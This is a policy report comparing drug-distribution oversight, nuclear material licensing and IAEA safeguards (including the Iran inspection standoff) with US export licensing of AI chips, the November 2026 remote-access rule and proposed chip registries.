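One weakness in the program's design was that it compared each pharmacy only with its own past purchases. A pharmacy that had been buying far too much for six months could continue at the same level without setting off an alert.

The larger problem was how employees handled the alerts. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the evidence in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017). Employees had deleted some held orders and reduced others until they looked normal, then shipped them without telling the DEA. When they asked questions, they often accepted whatever the pharmacy told them. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and Masters had no record of asking for their names. Another paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at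 $32, which makes little sense for a pharmacy that relies on insured patients. Employees sometimes noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but still did not report it.

According to the DEA, Masters had shipped millions of doses of oxycodone to eight illegitimate pharmacies in Florida and Nevada. The legal dispute was mainly about which orders counted as suspicious. The DEA's administrative judge thought Masters had to report an order only if the company's staff concluded that diversion was likely, and she found that Masters had substantially complied. The DEA's acting head overruled her, reasoning that suspicion requires much less evidence than likelihood, so Masters had to report every held order unless an investigation cleared it.

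The court agreed with him and upheld the decision to revoke Masters' registration. It explained that a distributor does not have to investigate a suspicious order if it reports the order and declines to ship it. To ship the order, it must first investigate properly and resolve the warning signs. Reducing an order kept some tablets off the market but hid the attempted purchase from the DEA, and the attempt was strong evidence about the pharmacy.

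*DEA Administrative Decisions* (Hull, 2018) says that the ruling created significant new requirements, but the court explicitly said that the DEA had imposed no new duties, and Hull had been one of Masters' lawyers. His complaint that the rules were unclear has some merit, though. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that companies seemed to apply different standards, and that the regulation did not require them to explain why an order was suspicious.

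Clearer rules would not remove the conflict of interest, because a distributor that reports an order honestly loses a sale and perhaps a customer. The know-your-customer checks in US chip export rules put sellers in a similar position. A system that relies on sellers' reports needs a regulator that checks the sellers' work and quickly punishes false or missing reports.

The DEA sent Masters a formal notice of the oxycodone charges in August 2013 but did not publish the revocation until September 2015. A company that receives such a notice can normally keep trading until the final decision. The agency can act faster by issuing an immediate suspension order, which stops a registrant from handling controlled drugs at once. The DEA issued 59 of these orders in fiscal year 2011 and only 6 in 2017. The number fell partly because two large operations against pill mills in Florida had ended. Officials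 also blamed a 2012 case in which a judge had criticized the DEA's evidence, and auditors found that investigators and agency lawyers worked together so badly that field staff became reluctant to propose suspensions. Most of the decline happened before Congress passed a 2016 law that made the orders harder to obtain.

Even revocation did not always last, because a former registrant could apply again the next day. One doctor who had lost his registration for serious misconduct moved to another state and applied through a different DEA field division, which gave him a new registration despite concerns from the division that had revoked the old one.

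## How are nuclear materials licensed, counted and inspected?

Nuclear rules are stricter than drug rules. In the United States, a pharmacy has one business day to report a theft of oxycodone, while a company that discovers a theft of plutonium has one hour. Governments license the nuclear companies on their territory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, inspects the countries themselves. Some proposals for international oversight of AI take the IAEA as their model.

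### The American license

In 1946, the first Atomic Energy Act gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear materials. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 so that private companies could build and run reactors, but they still needed a license to hold the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued these licenses since 1975.

The most closely guarded substances are "special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Nobody in the United States may own, receive, possess, use or transfer special nuclear material except under an NRC license or a narrow exemption, according to eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material* (2026).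 (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

The rules sort licensees into three categories. A company's category depends on how much material it holds and how easily someone could turn that material into a bomb:

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | – | – |
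| II | Over 500 g | Over 1 kg | 10 kg or more | – |
| III | Over 15 g | Over 15 g | Over 1 kg | 10 kg or more |

When a site holds both highly enriched uranium and plutonium, each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams of uranium-235 toward Category I. A site with 1 kilogram of plutonium and highly enriched uranium containing 3 kilograms of uranium-235 has a total of 5.5 kilograms and falls into Category I, although either amount alone would be in Category II. For physical security, the NRC can also combine the stocks at neighboring sites, so a company can't avoid stricter rules by splitting its material between two buildings. Category I plants must have armed guards, who have to practice against mock attackers.

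The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC take back nuclear material as soon as it revokes a license. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, the NRC can take the material before the usual hearings.

### Counting to the gram

eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (2026) requires licensees to report every transfer of one gram or more. The sender must file by the end of the next working day, and the recipient within ten days of the material's arrival. Importers must also test the material's weight and enrichment instead of relying on the foreign seller's figures.

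The reports go into a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, which projects how much material each licensee should have. The NRC compares that projection with the licensee's own reports. If the two differ, the licensee has 30 days to resolve the discrepancy. The DEA's ARCOS database also relies on reports from both sides, but it was much slower.

Companies must also measure the material they hold. Category I plants take inventory every two months at first, and can switch to every six months once the NRC is satisfied with their performance. Category II plants do it at least every nine months, and most large Category III plants do it every twelve months. An enrichment plant can't easily empty its machines for a count, so it must measure the uranium inside them every 65 days while they run.

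Six months is a long time if someone has stolen enough for a bomb. Category I plants must therefore monitor their processes between inventories. For the material that is easiest to carry off and use in a weapon, the monitoring must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 5 kilograms within three working days. (Plutonium again counts 2.5 times.)

The people who run the accounts must be independent of those who run production. In Categories I and II, the system must be able to detect false records even if two people collude and one of them has access to the material. These rules address a weakness obvious at the drug distributor Masters Pharmaceutical. Nuclear accountants still work for the company they are checking, but they don't have to meet its production targets.

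The NRC also licenses exports of reactors and nuclear fuel. For most significant exports, the buyer's country must first have an "agreement for cooperation" (defined in the eCFR's export rules) with the United States under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States keeps some control over the material after export because the country generally promises not to use the goods for explosives, to accept IAEA inspections, and to ask for American consent before passing the material on or extracting plutonium from the used fuel.

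### The treaty bargain

A national license can't stop a government from building a bomb in its own plants. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, tries to prevent this through an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits suppliers to share it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate toward disarmament.

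About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. A country can leave on three months' notice and keep the engineers it trained and the plants it built as a member. Allowing enrichment is the hardest part of the treaty to defend, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Countries without nuclear weapons also complain that the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes have done too little to disarm.

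The bargain has nevertheless given most governments a reason to let inspectors in. These governments get reactors, fuel and medical isotopes, as well as some assurance that their neighbors aren't building bombs.

### What the inspectors do

Inspections follow INFCIRC/153, a model agreement from the early 1970s. Its technical aim is to detect in time if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more).

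The figure for plutonium is somewhat larger than the about 6 kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses during manufacture. Critics have argued for decades that a skilled designer could use much less. The American threshold for Category I is stricter, at 2 kilograms of plutonium.

In a country with one power reactor, for example, the government first sends the IAEA the reactor's design, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The government then declares its opening stock of fuel and reports every later change. When inspectors return, they compare those reports with the operator's records, count the fuel assemblies, and test some of them with radiation detectors to make sure they aren't dummies.

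Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. An inspector puts a numbered seal on a storage container, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras record any movement of fuel at the cooling pond. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge", meaning that they measured the material once and nobody has been able to touch it since without leaving a trace.

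The faster a country could turn a material into a weapon, the more often inspectors need to visit. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium in used fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspections can make diversion risky, but they can't physically prevent it. By the IAEA's own estimates, a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so the agency could meet its one-month goal and still detect the diversion only after the parts were finished.

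### What a balance can and cannot detect

At a reactor, the fuel comes in separate assemblies, and counting them is fairly simple. (AI chips, which have serial numbers, are more like fuel assemblies in this respect.) Plants that handle powders, gases or liquids have a harder problem, because every figure in their accounts is a measurement with some error. They use material accounting, which compares the measured stock with the recorded receipts and shipments:

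material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

American regulations contain the same formula under the name "inventory difference".

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105 kilograms left, but it measures 104.2:

100 + 20 − 15 − 104.2 = 0.8 kg

A shortfall of 0.8 kilograms could result from theft, material stuck in pipes, or slightly inaccurate instruments. If the standard error of the calculation is 0.5 kilograms, the shortfall is 1.6 standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about once in 18 inventories, so an inspector who treated every such shortfall as theft would accuse many honest operators.

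The American rules for Category II plants require a report when the gap exceeds both three standard errors and a minimum weight. In this example, three standard errors is 1.5 kilograms, so a theft of 0.8 kilograms would not trigger a report. To stop plants from avoiding reports through poor measurement, the same rules limit the standard error to 0.125 percent of the "active inventory", which is roughly the sum of the four quantities in the equation. Here that sum is about 239 kilograms and the limit is about 0.3, so the plant's standard error of 0.5 kilograms would be too large.

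The measurement error grows with the size of the plant. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. A large one, such as Japan's Rokkasho plant at its design capacity, would handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the error is 1 percent, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the error. That is more than 260 kilograms, enough for about 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

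More frequent balances make sudden theft easier to detect. In one month the plant would handle about 667 kilograms, so a 1 percent error would be less than 7 kilograms. But someone who took 5 kilograms a month would have taken 60 by the end of the year without any one month looking suspicious. Adding up the monthly gaps would reveal the theft only if the measurement errors were random and partly canceled out. If the same badly calibrated instrument was wrong in the same direction every month, the errors would again add up to 80 kilograms over the year.

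Gaps like these do occur. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over 25 years, or about 3 percent of the total. The government later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the used fuel had contained. There was no evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, sensors in the pipework and samples they take themselves.

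### Iraq: the sites nobody declared

These methods all apply to material that a government has declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel, which was always there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

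Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to seize the inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb from it between two IAEA visits.

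Under INFCIRC/153, routine inspectors could go only to agreed points within declared facilities. The IAEA could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had little information on where to look. Its accounts for Iraq were correct but did not cover most of the weapons program.

The IAEA responded with two reforms. From 1992, it asked governments for the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, when previously the design was normally due only 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The larger reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that requires a country to also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, often on 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely.

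More than 140 countries have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but it is voluntary. If a country does not apply it, the IAEA can try to verify the nuclear material the country has declared but can't give credible assurance that there is no undeclared material.

### Iran: the stock that inspectors lost

Iran stopped applying both reforms in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States withdrew from a deal that limited the Iranian nuclear program. Inspectors also lost access that month to the workshops that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They still visited the declared plants, and before June 2025 they carried out inspections in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

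On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's 35-country board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain signs of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

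The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium stock, for June 13, 2025, appears in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran then had about 9,040 kilograms of uranium in the form used in centrifuges. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) likewise reports that this amount would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

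In July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed on new inspection procedures with the agency in September but canceled them in November, on the day the agency's board adopted another resolution about Iran's program. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026.

Satellite images have been a poor substitute for inspection. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but the images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency does not know exactly where Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant is. It had planned to examine the plant in June 2025 but canceled because of the attacks.

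In a report of November 13, 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. Inspectors could not verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, The Business Times reports. The only site they had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Seventeen months had passed since the attacks began, while the IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month.

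This does not show that Iran is making a bomb, and Grossi cautioned that having the stockpile does not mean Iran has a weapon, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. But the balance equation is no longer much use, because inspectors have a good figure for the opening stock and none for what Iran has since produced, moved or lost in the bombing. If they return and find 300 kilograms, they will have to decide whether the other 140 are under rubble or in a hidden store, and they may never be sure.

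The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but after finding Iran non-compliant, the board waited more than a year to give it time to cooperate, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board voted to report Iran on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times considered concrete action by the council unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the resolution, have vetoes there. The IAEA has no license to revoke and no police, so when a government refuses inspection and has an ally with a veto on the Security Council, the agency can do little more than report what it can't verify.

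Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full inspections while under threat of attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi did tell the board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He also maintains that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Four Western governments told the board in November that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

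Iran's legal argument looks weak, since it had failed for years to answer the IAEA's questions before the bombing began. Its practical worry is harder to dismiss, because inspectors need to know where the uranium is, and the same information would help an enemy plan an air strike. The US State Department has made this worse by offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to Iran on November 12 that the agency would try to protect confidential information.

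## Which licenses already apply to AI chips?

Companies need a US license to send advanced AI chips to certain countries or customers abroad. Since November 2026, foreign data centers have also needed one to start renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues these licenses. Nobody needs a license to own an AI chip in the United States.

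### Which chips and which buyers

Export rules sort goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. The most tightly controlled chips are in 3A090.a, which includes any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, such as the H100.

Less powerful chips also fall into 3A090.a if they have a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without this second test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and the customer could connect them.

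TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but American law still applies to them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to US export rules if its production depended on certain American technology, software or equipment. Those rules still apply when the chip is part of a foreign server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

An exporter has to check both where the chips are going and who will receive them. Before November 2026, shipments to about 40 countries needed a license whoever the buyer was, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 17, 2023, a license has also been required for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country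 Group D:5", wherever the chips are delivered. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA. ("Restricted countries" below means this group plus Macau.) A Chinese cloud company therefore needs a license even if its chips are delivered to Japan.

### How the rules developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls on October 7, 2022. The first version was based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) prevented this by dropping the connection test and adding one for performance density. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known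 as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Exporters were unsure which older controls still applied, and a Government Accountability Office decision added to the confusion (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS had almost automatically refused sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, but it began to consider them in January 2026.

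### How BIS decides an application

The exporter applies to BIS, which normally consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. A 1995 executive order gives them 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree with BIS, the application goes to a committee and can eventually reach the president. The process is supposed to take at most 90 days.

Whether BIS grants a license depends heavily on its review policy for the destination. Under a "presumption of approval", BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates are reviewed this way, and some need no license because BIS has already approved everyone who will receive or use the chips. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the license unless it finds a reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS considers each application without a presumption either way.

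The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which included Nvidia's H200 but not its newer Blackwell generation.

Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, the exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users, and an independent laboratory must test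 the chips before they leave the United States.

The 50 percent cap works somewhat like the DEA's quotas for oxycodone, since it rises with sales. It limits how many chips China receives relative to the United States but sets no absolute maximum. Few of these sales may take place. Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

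### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls. Operators there built data centers and sold computing time to customers in China. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but renting appeared to be legal, so Chinese developers had less need to smuggle them.

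The interim final rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026, is an attempt to stop this. It took effect the same day, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS did not write it alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

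A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. BIS adds up the compute those companies can use, so the data center's total size doesn't matter.

The threshold is fairly low. The equivalent 750 or so H100s would fill 94 eight-chip servers and draw around one megawatt. To convert the threshold into operations, divide by the bit length:

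12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would therefore perform:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOPs a year

That is far less than the largest training runs of 2026 used. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could perform about twice as many operations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated more than twice this much computing power as a small order, which companies could export without a license. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and 750 H100s can run many copies of a model at once.

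Counting linked data centers together makes sense for a training run, which needs fast connections between chips. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators without any of them reaching the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run a finished model or do many small experiments. American pharmacies exploited a similar weakness by splitting their oxycodone orders among several distributors.

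### Checking the customer's customers

The exporter's records of the data center's know-your-customer checks must cover whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

The rule also covers compute that a data center provides "for" a restricted company through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight, this includes renting chips to a Singaporean company, for example, that trains a model for a Chinese client or supplies a model to one. The exporter may be three or four steps away from that client. It can ask the data center for records, but the data center often won't know what its customers do with their models, and those customers have little reason to tell it.

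An exception lets the data center's restricted customers use as much compute as they like for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media, provided that they use that compute for nothing else and the exporter files a report. Systems designed or used to generate new content don't qualify. The exception spares companies such as online retailers a burden that would do little for national security. It also creates an obvious way to cheat, because the same chips can train a language model, and somebody would have to monitor the workload to notice.

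The exporter must also tell the recipient that any later change to the restricted use needs BIS's permission. This permission requirement applies to anyone who holds the chips, including operators that had no part in importing them and American companies' foreign data centers.

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily retrieve chips from a data center in Malaysia, but an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to cooperate. Legal 500 points out that the rule does not explain what happens to a data center that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision when the 90 days end.

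### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over goods, software and technology that cross borders or are transferred to someone else. BIS used to advise cloud companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider does not send the customer any of these items. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the law to remote access. WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law and doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without it.

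BIS now reasons that when a data center begins to serve restricted customers, the use of its chips changes. Export regulations already treat a change of use within a foreign country as a "transfer", and BIS can require a license for transfers. This argument is reasonable for new customers but weaker for a data center that was already serving Chinese companies before November 19, since it is using its chips exactly as before. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition such a data center would be violating.

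BIS also claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. The 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS says this always covered cases where such a company remotely used more than half of a data center's compute, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable".

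The 2023 wording of the regulation gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only limited support. Its example is a Chinese cloud provider located abroad, which would normally hold the chips itself. An exporter who read that example together with BIS's advice on cloud computing had good reason to think renting was allowed.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS decides these applications case by case, and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. It can add other countries, and it threatens import restrictions and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion.

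No license is necessary under this part of the rule if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Instead, the seller must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The National Law Review's list of required contents includes the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, but not serial numbers. The reports resemble the ARCOS reports on controlled drugs, but they cover only a small part of the market.

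Here is how the rules would apply to a shipment of 2,000 H100s, leaving aside special exceptions:

| Recipient | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A company in China | Yes, because of the destination |
| A Chinese company's data center in Japan | Yes, because of the owner's headquarters |
| A Malaysian data center with only local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American company's data center in Malaysia with only local customers | No, but the seller must report the shipment |
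| The same American data center, renting 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese data center renting 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| An American company's data center in Texas | No |

### Chip designers and fabs

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign fab to make it. A fab can't always tell from a design what the finished chip will do, particularly if another company will package it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore told fabs and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless someone could show otherwise.

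A fab could overcome the presumption by dealing with an "approved" designer, which BIS has vetted and listed, or an "authorized" one, which qualifies partly by having its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries. The fab could also overcome it if the fab itself or an approved packaging firm vouched that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

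The November rule removes the transistor option for designers in many countries, including China and the five newly added ones. Previously, TSMC could package a Singaporean company's advanced car chip, confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and ship it. Now the company generally needs BIS's approval first, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

For chips that do belong in 3A090.a, fabs and packaging firms now need a license to ship to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who can't become authorized and must get approval instead. The requirement comes close to a license for making AI chips, since a fab has little reason to produce a chip it can't deliver. But it applies only when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so an American fab can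 still sell to a customer in the United States without a license.

### The bills in Congress

BIS can change its review policies quickly, as it did for the H200, and some members of Congress want to limit that freedom. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, which could give that part of the November rule a stronger legal basis.

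The Match Act would further restrict which chipmaking machines ASML, the Japanese company Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers can sell to China. The United States would first negotiate with its allies and then apply the controls abroad itself. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing some of the machines already in China, but the current one lets them do so with American permission. The servicing rule could matter a great deal, because lithography machines need regular maintenance.

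On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach both bills to the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be trackable. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Pressure for tighter controls had grown during November after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not passed the final defense bill. It has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the three measures had a good chance of becoming law. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House had a similar measure removed from that year's bill.

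### Compared with drug and nuclear licenses

An export license has most of the usual features of a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse it or attach conditions, and can require the exporter to keep records, normally for five years. A license usually lasts four years. Exporting without a required license can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

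BIS has more freedom than the FDA or the NRC. It can suspend or revoke a license without notice, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of its decisions from ordinary judicial review. Masters Pharmaceutical kept trading for two years after the DEA formally accused it and then took its case to a federal appeals court. A chip exporter could lose its license immediately, with little chance of getting a court to restore it. That speed helps in an emergency, but it also makes it easier for a government to grant or refuse licenses for political reasons.

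Revoking an export license achieves much less once the chips have arrived. The NRC can seize nuclear material when it revokes a license, but an exported H100 keeps working in its foreign data center. BIS can send officials to check on a buyer abroad, but they need the host government's cooperation.

The agencies also check different things. The NRC checks whether a company can keep plutonium safe, and the FDA checks whether a drug works and whether the factory makes it properly. BIS mainly checks who will use the chips and in which country. It doesn't test the models that buyers train, and a careless developer from a friendly country may need no license. The controls are meant to keep advanced AI away from rival governments and do little about accidents or misuse elsewhere.

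These licenses do even less inside the United States. An American company can buy 100,000 H100s, connect them, train a frontier model and rent the chips out without asking BIS for permission. Because the November rule concerns foreign data centers, it doesn't appear to stop a Chinese developer from renting 1,000 H100s in Texas on the American operator's terms. If the Texas company later sells its chips to another American firm, neither has to report the sale, so BIS may have no record of who last owned a chip that turns up in China.

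## Can AI chips be counted and traced like drugs or uranium?

BIS could trace such a chip more easily if owners had to report every sale to a chip registry. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, described an early version in 2023. He wanted inspectors to check how companies had used their chips, which required knowing who had them. A year later, Sastry and colleagues listed an international registry among their policy options.

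### From the fab to the scrapyard

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) present the most complete design for tracing chips in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide, and one of them belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Chipmakers would report how many chips they make and who buys them. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier during manufacture, either in the hardware or linked to its built-in software. A central database would record each chip's owners, location and declared use.

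Suppose a fab makes 10,000 working chips and 1,000 defective ones. It should report both numbers to the registry, because a dishonest employee could otherwise write off good chips as defective and sell them. A server maker installs the working chips in machines and sells 500 of these, containing 4,000 chips, to a data center in Malaysia. The buyer and seller both report the sale, so the registry can compare their reports. If the data center later moves 800 chips to Indonesia, it reports the move even though the owner is the same.

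After some years, the owner sells or scraps the chips. Scrapping needs as much care as selling, since a smuggler could declare working chips destroyed and ship them to China. A recycler might have to certify that it received and crushed the chips.

Auditors would compare the registry with the fab's output logs, customs papers and the buyers' own records, sometimes during surprise visits. Software would check for anomalies, such as a chip that belongs to one laboratory but reports from another region. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an international body modeled on the IAEA run the system. The body might have no formal power over governments, but it could warn national regulators, who could cut off an offender's supply of chips or software updates.

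They would also limit how many chips companies may make, with quotas modeled on the DEA's. For a decade, the DEA raised its oxycodone quotas as sales rose, so an agency setting chip quotas would need some measure of legitimate demand other than last year's orders.

A new registry would start out incomplete, because companies already own millions of AI chips. Owners would have to declare their existing stock, much as governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. An owner could hide chips by leaving them out of that first declaration, and later records would still be consistent with it.

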